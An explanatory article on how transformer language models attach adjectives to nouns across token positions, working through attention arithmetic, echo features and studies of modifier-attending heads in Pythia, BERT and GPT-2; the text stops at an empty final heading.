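# How language models attach adjectives to nouns across token positions

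## Why the modifier and its noun must be connected

The phrases "red square and blue circle" and "blue square and red circle" use the same five words but describe different pictures. "Red" and "blue" are modifiers, words that describe a noun, and an English reader tells the phrases apart by attaching each adjective to the noun after it. A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, needs a procedure with the same effect to reliably say what colour the square is. Binding is the model's record of which attribute belongs to which thing.

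Binding needs an explanation because of the way neural networks represent words. They work on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to represent several words at once is to add up their vectors. Suppose that each vector has four entries, which stand for red, blue, square and circle in that order. The sum for the first phrase is then

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

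The second phrase adds the same four vectors in a different order and also comes to (1, 1, 1, 1). The word "and" contributes equally to both, and longer or less tidy vectors would not help, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same summed representation as a capybara perched on a duck. For a single object, the sum is unambiguous because red plus square can only mean a red square. With two objects, the binding problem arises because the sum shows that both colours and both shapes are present, but not which colour goes with which shape.

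The name comes from research on the brain, where different groups of cells respond to colour, orientation and movement. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register these features separately and in parallel, and that focused attention is the "glue" that joins them into objects. In one of their experiments, six people searched cards of up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, the search times fitted a scan of one letter at a time, at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds. The theory also predicts "illusory conjunctions", in which a distracted observer sees the colour of one item on the shape of another. Treisman and Schmidt reported such errors for coloured letters that people saw while also identifying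 digits, although *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes them to a task that was too complex to do all at once.

The same difficulty arises in artificial neural networks. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace it to Rosenblatt's work of 1961 and illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, whose pooled features fit a green apple and a red pear equally well. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the problem as part of their argument against neural networks as models of thought. If a network stores a sentence as a set of features such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A separate feature for every combination would fix this, but the number of features would approach the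 number of sentences in the language. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replied with a scheme that multiplies each variable's vector by its value's vector before adding the results, so that the sum preserves which value belongs to which variable. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that models that process images are still markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially when objects are crowded together or share features.

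### From words to vectors at positions

Most current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; short common words such as "red" and "square" are usually one token each. A token's place in the input is its position. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, then keeps a separate running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of several attention heads to this vector, then adds the output of an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

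An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes a query vector at the position doing the reading, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can read from. To determine how much to read from each position, the head scores the query against each key and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, which carry the information being moved, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the reading position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It can combine information already in that position's vector but cannot fetch information from other positions, so any connection between "red" and "square" has to pass through attention.

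Text-generating models also have a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "red square", the position of "square" can use information from "red", but the vector at "red" is the same whether "square" or "circle" follows. When an English adjective precedes its noun, the noun's position is therefore the first where information about both words can be combined. In "the square is red", that position is "red". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that for the same reason a model processing "Tim loves tea" cannot add information about "tea" to the vector at "Tim". They also summarise earlier studies as finding that models gather information about a group of related words at the group's last word.

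Keeping one vector per position removes part of the binding problem. The model never has to merge "red" and "blue" into a single total, and it has information about where each word stands, so the two phrases differ from the start. But nothing yet connects each adjective to its noun. The starting vector at "square" comes from the same table entry whether the word before it is "red" or "blue". The same problem arises in a sentence by the linguist Jackendoff, "The little star's beside a big star". *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* uses this sentence to argue that language requires far more bindings than the usual visual examples. Both "star" tokens start from the same table entry, and until the first layer runs, only their positions distinguish the little star from the big one.

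### Four possible solutions

The most direct solution is for an attention head at "square" to read from "red" and copy the colour into the noun's residual stream. Later positions then need to read only from the vector at "square", which holds both shape and colour. An experimenter would find the colour itself in that vector, and the model could still answer questions about the square even if later positions lost all access to "red".

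A model could also leave the colour at the adjective and add one tag to both "red" and "square", and a different tag to both "blue" and "circle". Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call such a tag a binding ID in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, and Wattenberg and Viégas have speculated that something like it might link adjectives with their nouns. To answer a question about the square, the model would find "square" and look for the colour with the same tag. The noun's vector would then contain the shape and the tag but no colour, and the tag would be the same for a red square as for a yellow star in the same place in the list. The causal mask prevents "red" from receiving information from "square", so the tag at "red" cannot depend on the noun, but it could depend on how many items came before.

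A model could match colours to shapes by their order, without any extra marker. Asked about the square in "red square and blue circle", it could work out that the square is the first shape and return the first colour. An experimenter would then find at most a record of the noun's place, such as "first", at the noun's position. This method works when each shape has one colour, but it would fail on "a red square, a circle and a blue star", where the second colour belongs to the third shape.

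Finally, the model might not connect the adjective to the noun until a question arrives. The vector at "square" would then contain the word and perhaps its position, but no tag and no information about the adjective. The model would have to make the connection at the question's tokens, in more than one step. The vector at "red" contains no information about the word after it, so no attention head can search directly for a colour that comes before "square". One head would have to find "square", and a later one would have to use the position of "square" to find the word before it.

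Late connection is easy to mistake for the other solutions because all of them involve some retrieval once there is a question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in one small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the information for retrieving an answer builds up at the last position of the prompt in layers 16 to 18. This alone does not show whether the model had already connected the items while reading the list. Evidence for late connection would have to show that the noun's vector gained nothing from the adjective before the question.

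A model can use more than one of these solutions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that nine models used a mixture of three methods. They retrieved the answer by its place in the order, by matching the word in the question, and by following a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of twenty groups, place explained only about 20% of the Gemma model's behaviour in the middle of the list. The tasks involved separate entities, such as people and the foods they love, so the findings apply to adjectives only by analogy.

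### How experiments can tell them apart

In activation patching, researchers replace a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from a run on another input, then measure how the output changes. A change shows that the vector affects the output, but it doesn't show which part of the vector matters or which later components carry its effect.

Ablation means switching off a head, or a single attention link such as the one from "square" to "red", and measuring which answers get worse. It does not show what information the missing part carried. If no answers get worse, the part may still have been in use, because later components can compensate for its loss, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair.

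A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the colour, from the vector at "square". A high score shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. If some head adds a trace of the preceding word to every position, the probe will succeed even when no later layer reads that trace.

The four solutions imply different results. Suppose a model has read "red square and blue circle" and must name the colour of the square. In the patching test, the experimenter replaces the vector at "square" with the one from "green circle and yellow square".

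| Solution | Colour probe at "square" | Answer after patching "square" | Cutting the link from "square" to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finds red | Yellow | The colour is missing at "square" |
| Shared tag | Finds no colour | Blue | No effect, unless "square" gets its tag through this link |
| Order | Finds no colour | Red, or blue if the vector records its place | No effect |
| Late connection | Finds no colour | Red, or blue if the vector records its place | No effect |

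"Yellow" would be the easiest answer to interpret, because the original text does not contain the word, so the colour must have come from the noun's vector. "Blue" is harder. In the second text "square" belongs to the second pair, so its vector could carry either that pair's tag or just a record of having come second. Feng and Steinhardt separate these cases with another intervention, which changes the position information that the attention heads use without changing the vectors. Swapping the positions should swap the answers if the binding depends on position, but should leave them unchanged if it depends on tags, because the tags are stored in the vectors.

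The result also depends on the layer patched. Before the first layer, the two vectors for "square" are identical except for any positional information, so patching there would not bring in "yellow" even in a model that copies, because the heads would still copy "red" afterwards. Patching after the question's positions have already received information from "square" is too late to change the answer. An answer of "red" from a patch at one layer is therefore weak evidence against copying, and experimenters usually repeat the patch at each layer.

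## One attention head worked by hand

Copying a colour onto a noun takes one attention head and a few lines of arithmetic. Take "red square and blue circle" again and follow a head at "circle", the last of the five tokens. The score of each position is the dot product of the query at "circle" and the key at that position (multiply matching entries and add up the results), divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

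w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_5))

Suppose the scores are 4 for "blue", 2 for "red" and 0 for "square", "and" and "circle" itself. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.39 and three 1s, which add up to 64.99. "Blue" therefore gets a weight of 0.84, "red" gets 0.11, and the other three get about 0.015 each.

Let W_V be the matrix that produces the values, and W_O the one that the head applies to their weighted sum. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the two matrices act as a single one, A = W_O W_V. If x stands for the old vector at each position, the new vector at "circle" is

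x_circle + 0.84 A x_blue + 0.11 A x_red + 0.015 A (x_square + x_and + x_circle)

This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also set aside. The old vector for "circle" remains as one term of the sum, and the head adds mostly "blue" to it. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, while A determines which part of it moves and in what form. Training fixes A, so the head writes "blue" onto "circle" in the same form as it would onto "banjo".

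### A separate direction for modifiers

The simplest choice for A would be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If a head attends only to the previous token, the vector at the second word would then be chocolate plus milk for both "chocolate milk" and "milk chocolate". A later layer couldn't distinguish the drink from the bar, so the ambiguity of the plain sum would return within a single position.

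Wattenberg and Viégas describe a standard remedy, additive matrix binding. It represents an ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Swapping x and y now changes the result. A head that reads only from the previous token does something very similar. If t_i is the vector at position i, the head produces

t_i' = t_i + A t_(i−1)

The current word keeps its own form and the previous word arrives transformed by A.

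Suppose each vector has six entries. The first four mean that the word at this position is red, blue, square or circle, and the last two mean "red as a modifier" and "blue as a modifier". A moves the first entry to the fifth place and the second to the sixth, and discards everything else. With the weights above, "circle" changes from (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.11, 0.84), which represents a circle with a strong blue modifier and a weak red one. If A were the identity matrix, the result would be about (0.11, 0.84, 0.015, 1.015, 0, 0), and the entry that normally means "this word is blue" would be close to 1.

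In real models, a feature such as "red" is usually a direction, a pattern across many entries, rather than a single reserved entry as in this example. If A is a random rotation of a space with many dimensions, it turns the direction for "red" into one almost at right angles to all the original feature directions. A later layer can then read the modifier by taking the dot product with the new direction, with little interference from the noun. Elhage and colleagues likewise believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about tokens other than the current one.

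Wattenberg and Viégas call the match with real attention inexact. Real layers include nonlinear steps, a trained matrix may be close to the identity, and different heads may write in directions that are not well separated. Elhage and colleagues say that one head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands, so a head can copy only part of what the vector at "red" contains.

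If a model works this way, researchers who list its features will find many of them twice. They often make such lists with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set. If there are m underlying features, and each can appear either as the current word's own or as a copy from the previous word, the autoencoder will tend to learn 2m directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

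A probe trained to detect "red" at the adjective would learn the original direction and might find almost nothing at "square", even if the colour is there as an echo. The experimenter therefore has to train the probe at the noun. Echoes can also complicate interventions, because the best direction for predicting what a model will do may be a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas give the hypothetical example of a detector of toxic text. If the detector has learned the direction for "the previous word was toxic", subtracting that direction leaves the toxicity of the current word in place.

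GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, may contain echoes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes features in its layer 3 that respond to repeated tokens, such as a "16" that has already appeared in the text. Their activity comes mainly from the earlier copy. A single matrix that maps many such features onto their originals would be stronger evidence, and Wattenberg and Viégas propose testing for one.

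### How much of the wrong colour arrives

"Circle" received some red as well as blue. To find the proportion, divide the weight on "red" by the weight on "blue". Both have the same total underneath, which cancels:

w_red / w_blue = e^(s_red) / e^(s_blue) = e^(s_red − s_blue) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

The leakage depends only on the difference between the two scores, whatever the other tokens score. Keeping "blue" at 4 and changing the score of "red" gives:

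| Score of "red" | Difference | Weight on "blue" | Weight on "red" | Wrong over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

Each extra point of difference in score cuts the leakage by a factor of about 2.7, but no finite difference removes it. Small leaks can also add up. If eight earlier adjectives each score 2 points below the right one, their combined weight is 8 × 0.135 = 1.08 times the weight on the right one. Eight different colours would spread this weight over eight directions, but if all eight are "red" and the right one is "blue", the noun ends up slightly more red than blue.

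These are ratios of attention weights, and a weight measures how much is copied only when the value vectors have similar lengths. Elhage and colleagues note that when nothing in the text matches, heads often put their weight on a default token, such as the first one. The value vector there is small, so a large weight copies very little. In a prompt that begins with "red", heavy attention to "red" could be this default behaviour, unrelated to colour.

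*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets the same equation as approximate symbolic binding of the kind Smolensky proposed. In this interpretation, keys stand for roles such as "subject", values stand for whatever fills those roles, and the attention weights retrieve a filler by matching its role. The residual stream holds the accumulated results. The interpretation fits best when the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles and the head concentrates its weight on few tokens, which in the table means a large score difference.

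Dhayalkar also explains where this interpretation fails. Learned keys overlap, one head often does several jobs, attention can spread over many tokens, and mixing across layers obscures what belongs to what. The article is a conceptual synthesis that reports no experiments, though it proposes some, such as measuring how well a probe recovers a filler when given its role. The equation also differs from Smolensky's binding, which multiplies role and filler so that the product contains both. An attention head uses the key to find "blue" and then adds only the value. The position where the copy lands and the direction in which A writes it tie the colour to the circle, so the analogy suits retrieval better than storage.

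### Leakage runs forwards

The calculation at "square" is shorter because the causal mask leaves only "red" and "square" itself. If their scores are 4 and 0, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. "Blue" comes later, so its weight is exactly zero in every layer and no information from it can reach "square".

"Red" can reach "circle" by two routes. One is direct, with a weight of 0.11. The other goes through "square". A first-layer head copies "red" onto "square" with weight 0.98, and a second-layer head at "circle" then reads from "square". If the second head gives "square" a weight of 0.1, it carries 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 of "red", nearly as much as the direct route. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The two heads' matrices multiply, as their weights do, so the colour arrives as BA x_red, where B is the second head's matrix. A later layer could in principle distinguish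 this from the circle's own modifier, which arrives as A x_blue. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they analysed, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that larger models use them more.

A model that copies should therefore make lopsided errors. The vector at "circle" may pick up some red, but the vector at "square" cannot pick up blue. If the model answers that the square is blue, the mistake must have happened at a later position, such as where it processes the question.

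One way around the mask is to give the model the text twice. In the second copy, "red" can attend to the first "square", and "square" can attend to the first "blue". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated whole prompts for seven models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, which rules out length as the cause. With step-by-step reasoning there were 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties, perhaps because a model that reasons often begins by restating the question. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict keeps most of the benefit, with 59.4% of the memory that full repetition needs for stored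 keys and values. Neither paper tests adjectives, but both support the general point that the mask leaves early tokens short of information.

### When the noun comes first

In "the square is red", the noun cannot receive the modifier because "red" comes after it. The same is true of French "carré rouge", literally "square red". Dryer's *Order of Adjective and Noun* counts 879 languages that usually put the noun first, as French does, and 373 that usually put the adjective first, as English does. French also uses both orders in one phrase. In "petit carré rouge" ("small red square"), "petit" can reach the noun's position but "rouge" cannot.

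In "red square", a head at "square" copies "red" to the noun's position. When the noun comes first, a head at "red" can instead copy "square" to the adjective's position. To answer "What colour is the square?", the model then attends to the position with the copied "square" and outputs the word at that position, "red".

The question "What is red?" is harder because the answer is "square", whose vector contains nothing about red. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that in cases like this the model needs a pointer. With one, the model would find "red" in this sentence by matching it to the question, read a reference to the noun there, and follow that reference back to "square".

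A shared tag would also work, and more easily than in English, because "red" comes after "square" here and can receive a tag that depends on the noun. Alternatively, a token after both words, such as the full stop, could read from each of them.

If a probe finds no "rouge" at "carré", that isn't evidence against binding, because the mask guarantees that result. If a model copies modifiers onto nouns in English, it needs a different mechanism for most French adjectives.

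### Several adjectives for one noun

So far, one adjective has stood directly before its noun, so a previous-token head and a head that matches content could give the same result. Their results can differ for "big red wooden box". At "box", the previous-token head reads only "wooden". In the same layer, it also copies "red" to the position of "wooden" and "big" to the position of "red". A similar head in the next layer can then fetch "red" from the position of "wooden", and a third can fetch "big". Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that read one token back but none that read two tokens back, and they suggest that such chains may make the second kind unnecessary.

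A content-matching head could give all three adjectives high scores. If each adjective scores 4 and "box" scores 0, the weights are 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.006. The head collects information from all three adjectives in one step, but each contributes at only a third of full strength because the weights must sum to one. The head also loses the order of the adjectives, which matters little for a box.

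A head that matches only on content, by checking whether a word is a colour, would give "red" and "blue" the same score at "circle". The difference in score would be 0, so the ratio of their attention weights would be e^0 = 1, and "circle" would receive as much from "red" as from "blue". The 2-point difference in the worked example must therefore have another source, most simply a preference for nearby tokens.

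Distance is not always a good guide either. In "red and shiny square", the previous-token head finds "shiny" and would need two more layers to bring "red" across the "and". A content-matching head can read both adjectives directly. But in the caption-like list "red circle shiny square", "red" belongs to the circle. Both phrases have "red", "shiny" and "square" in the same positions, with identical vectors in the first layer, so a first-layer head at "square" gives "red" and "shiny" the same scores in both. It must copy "red" to the square in both phrases or in neither, so it will get one of them wrong.

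Because of the mask, no layer can mark "red" itself as already attached to a noun. But a first layer can record at "shiny" or "square" whether "and" or "circle" came before, and that record can control whether a head in a later layer reads from "red". Selecting the right modifier can therefore take two layers even when copying it takes only one.

### Adjectives that change the noun

Since A is the same for every noun, the head copies the same "small" onto "elephant" as onto "mouse". This is nearly enough for "red square", because a red square is both red and square. But a small elephant is small for an elephant and still a large animal, and a fake gun is usually not a gun. A list that contains "fake" and "gun" leaves out how "fake" changes the meaning of "gun".

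*Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) makes this objection using the example "good knife", which means good as a knife. Adding the vector for "good" to a noun's vector, or multiplying the two, applies the same transformation to every noun. The paper proposes instead that each noun supply a rotation that turns the adjective's vector towards the relevant quality.

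A transformer can combine the adjective and noun with its ordinary MLP. Once attention has copied "small" to the position of "elephant", the MLP there receives both words in one vector. An invented example is a unit that adds the entry for "small as a modifier" to the entry for "elephant", subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A copy of strength 0.84 gives 0.84 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.34, so the unit switches on and can add information about small elephants to the vector. "Elephant" alone gives −0.5, so the unit stays off. It also stays off when "small" has leaked from another phrase at strength 0.11, so a model could use such units to filter out small leaks. In this example, copying the adjective is a step towards combining the words, not an alternative to it.

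For plain adjectives, adding the adjective's vector to the noun's works surprisingly well. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) studied embedding models, which turn a whole phrase into one vector. It combined 25 adjectives of colour, material, size and shape with 25 nouns. In models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. The result is only weak evidence about binding, since each phrase contained only one object. The study also included no adjectives like "fake". According to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), most earlier computational work on combining adjective and noun vectors left out such adjectives too.

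Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models questions of the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?" and compared the answers with human ratings of 798 adjective–noun pairs. People's answers depend on the noun as well as the adjective. A fake watch is typically a watch, whereas a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill. Context matters too, since a fake crowd of paid actors is more of a crowd than one of painted dummies. When a short text made the answer clear, the larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, performed about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on pairs that never occurred in a large sample of web text as on common ones, so they were probably not recalling stored answers. Without context, the best model matched the spread of human ratings on at most 75% of the pairs. These results show that models can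 combine the two words, but not at which position or in which layer they do it.

One test in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) checks whether a model accepts that a small elephant is an animal but rejects that it is a small animal. The test covered twelve open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters. When prompted, the models scored between 33 and 43 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false answers. Five scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Yet linear probes on the models' internal vectors predicted the right answer better than a random baseline, usually best in the middle layers.

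The low scores may partly reflect the test. Ross and colleagues warn that it sorts adjectives into fixed classes, although the same adjective can behave differently with another noun or context. The form of the question also seems to matter. On a related test, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 78 to 18 after the model was trained to follow instructions, which is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge about adjectives. The probes read vectors that encode the whole question, so they do not show that the combination forms at the noun. Dhar and colleagues suggest activation patching to test whether the models use the combination.

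## Heads that look from a noun back to its modifier

The arithmetic for "circle" was based on an attention head that gives most of its weight to "blue". Researchers check whether trained models have such heads by running ordinary sentences through a model and recording where each head attends. The results are hard to interpret in English because most adjectives come directly before their nouns. A head that always attends to the previous word will find most of them without any sensitivity to grammar.

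### Adjectives and neighbouring words

In 2019 three groups compared attention heads with grammatical analyses of the same sentences. For each word, they found the word to which the head gave the most attention weight and checked whether the two were grammatically related, for example as an adjective and its noun. They compared each head's accuracy with that of a baseline that always picks the same relative position, such as the word just before the noun.

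*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the English sentence. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied the smaller version of BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) studied the larger version. Neither BERT nor the encoder has a causal mask, so an adjective can also attend to the noun after it. The table shows the percentage of adjective–noun pairs that the best head found.

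| Model and text | Direction of attention | Best head | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation encoder, WMT corpus | Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 |
| Translation encoder, film subtitles | Noun to adjective | 81 | 80 |
| Translation encoder, WMT corpus | Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 |
| Translation encoder, film subtitles | Adjective to noun | 81 | 80 |
| BERT-base, newspaper text | Adjective to noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
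| BERT-large, mixed text | Either | 84.0 | 78.7 |

When the adjective comes first, a text-generating model can only look from the noun back to the adjective, and in that direction the best head beats the guess by one or two percentage points. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if it is at least 10% more accurate than the guess, and neither of these heads is. The guess is already right most of the time, which leaves little room for improvement, but going from 72% to 74% still closes only 7% of the gap to a perfect score. For direct objects, Clark and colleagues found a head that picks out the verb 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the guess, which closes 78% of the gap.

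Training clearly matters, because a BERT with random weights reached only 11.1% on adjectives in the test by Htut and colleagues. But the heads may have learned little more than to attend to neighbouring words. That is still useful, because when Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, the heads that attend to neighbours or to grammatically related words were the last to be removed. The model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

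Text-generating models have previous-token heads too. A head can find the previous token by scoring later positions higher than earlier ones but giving its own position a low score. The mask removes all positions after its own, so the previous token gets the highest score. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, traced these heads in Pythia, a family of open English models with saved copies from many stages of training. He examined four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting values.

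Strong attention to the previous token appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models it appeared slightly earlier and became stronger. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention weights, so the study doesn't show what the heads contribute to predictions.

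### "Marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies attention from nouns to their modifiers in the same family of models, using nouns with more than one meaning. In "She liked the marinated lamb" the lamb is meat, and in "She liked the friendly lamb" it is an animal. The sentences differ only in the modifier, so any difference between the two vectors at "lamb" must come from information that attention brought from the modifier.

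The test used 504 pairs of sentences, six for each of 84 nouns. Each noun appeared in four sentences, two for each meaning. People had rated how related the noun's two uses in each pair were, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). Rivière and Trott left out the original dataset's verbs because the words that settle a verb's meaning come after it, as in "broke the promise", so the causal mask hides them from the verb's position.

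For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors at the noun, which depends on the angle between them. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the human ratings that the distances in each layer accounted for. In its best layer, the 14-million-parameter model reached 0.15. The 410-million model reached 0.524, and the best of the nine models, with 6.9 billion parameters, reached 0.598. Agreement between people was 0.64. Size mattered less beyond the 410-million model, which scored 92% as high as the 12-billion model with about 3% of its parameters.

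These results show that the noun's vector changes with the modifier while the model is still processing the text, in a way that tracks meaning. Late connection cannot explain this. Neither can a record of the noun's place in the order or a binding ID that depends only on place, which would be the same for "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The model may use tags and order for other purposes, but in these phrases some information about the modifier reaches the noun. That information could be a copy of "marinated", or the model could just as well have moved the vector for "lamb" towards meat and away from animals, since the distances would look much the same.

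To find the heads responsible, Rivière and Trott tracked R² and the attention from noun to modifier during training, using 154 checkpoints of 14M and 20 of 410M. R² rose sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, 14M had nearly reached its final score, while the larger models kept improving. Over the same steps, two heads in layer 3 of 14M, labeled (3,1) and (3,2), began to attend to the modifier. By the end of training, (3,2) gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76, far more than any other head did. 410M had many candidate heads, mostly in layers 1 to 4, with a few in the last three layers.

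The match in timing is weak evidence that these heads cause the improvement, because a lot else changes at the same point. Previous-token heads also appear then, in the same layers. The head with the most attention to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half of the nine runs of 14M and in layer 4 in the rest, as Trott had found for attention to the previous token. The models also learn around then that "wooden beam" is more likely than "beam wooden". The modifier came directly before the noun in every original sentence, so (3,2) might be a plain previous-token head.

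### Moving the modifier away

Rivière and Trott tested this possibility in two ways. They first subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the modifier. The difference would be zero if a head treated all previous tokens alike. In 14M, heads (3,1) and (3,2) both had a positive difference during training, but only (3,2) still had one at the end. In 410M, 11 heads had a positive difference.

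They then put "sort of" or "kind of" between the two words in 310 sentences, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of", which suggests that it mostly attends to the adjacent word, though it gives modifiers extra attention. Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", three tokens back, and was the only head in 14M to do so. In 410M, several heads still attended to the modifier, in layers ranging from 1 to 24.

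A head that attends across "sort of" does more than attend to the previous token, but it may not be specific to modifiers. In another 360 sentences, a verb or noun determined the meaning of another word, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", or "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". In the 14M model, the heads that attended to these verbs and nouns were almost entirely different from those that attended to adjectives, and most were in layer 6. In the 410M model, a few heads, such as (1,7) and (1,14), attended to the informative word whether it was an adjective, a verb or a noun.

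Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that the larger model has more general heads for working out what a word means. Such generality could be a problem for binding, because a head at "lamb" that attends to any helpful word might also attend to one that describes something else. The original sentences don't test for this, since the modifier before the noun is their only clue to its meaning. A sentence such as "The friendly cook served the marinated lamb" would be a harder test, because "friendly" suits a live lamb but describes the cook. "Red square and blue circle" poses the same difficulty.

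### Switching the heads off

Rivière and Trott then disabled a head's query-key circuit (Ferrando and colleagues' term), which determines where the head attends, and left alone the part that determines what it carries. In one version, they set the query and key matrices to zero, so the words no longer affected the head's attention. In the other, they restored the matrices' values from the first step of training. In both versions, the head still carried information but no longer picked out the modifier. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

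In 14M, setting (3,1) and (3,2) to zero lowered R² in layer 3 by 0.03 more than the same change to the comparison heads, a large loss for a model whose final score is 0.15. As a share of the intact model's score, the extra loss was 21 percentage points, and it was 33 when the values from step 1 were used instead of zero. Disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training and disabling (3,2) did more harm later, a change that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

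In the 410M model, the extra loss averaged 0.001 across layers. There was no extra loss in layer 24, where the distances fit the human ratings best. The effect appeared mostly in the first twelve layers, so by the end of the model other components had compensated for it or had never depended on these heads.

Rivière and Trott attribute the difference to redundancy. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so several heads in the larger model may do the same job. This is plausible, but the choice of heads could also contribute. They picked six heads in 410M using a score that combined all the tests above, and they acknowledge that the heads that behave most consistently across different sentences need not matter most for the original sentences. Disabling larger and larger groups of heads would test redundancy more directly. If the heads are redundant, disabling many together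 should reduce performance by much more than the sum of the reductions from disabling each one alone.

The experiment left the value matrices unchanged, so it gives no direct evidence about what the heads write at the noun. It shows that 14M must attend to the modifier to separate the meanings of "lamb", which fits the copy formula but does not test its matrix A. Rivière and Trott also leave open whether the same heads work on nouns with one meaning, as in "marinated pork". That question matters for "red square", where the adjective adds a property to the noun and has no second meaning to rule out.

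Heads with even clearer grammatical patterns can matter little. GPT-2 Small has four heads that attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend to the wrong noun in 48 sentences. After "The woman by the window is", for example, "amused" suits the woman and "dusty" suits the window. They scored the model's preference between such words on a scale where 1 matches its predictions when the woman is the only noun, and 0 matches its predictions when the window is the only noun.

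The score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still treated the woman as the subject. Random sets of four heads had a larger effect on this score than the subject heads in 12% of simulations, which is too often to show that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which covered every possible next word, the random sets had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations.

Timkey and Linzen suggest redundancy as one explanation. Another is that the heads mattered earlier in training and kept their attention pattern after the model had learned other ways to do the same task. Head (3,1) in Pythia similarly became less important, although another head in the same layer took over its role. The GPT-2 experiment concerns subjects and verbs in one small model, but it is a reason not to conclude much from the 0.76 of head (3,2) without the ablation.

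### Modifiers after the noun

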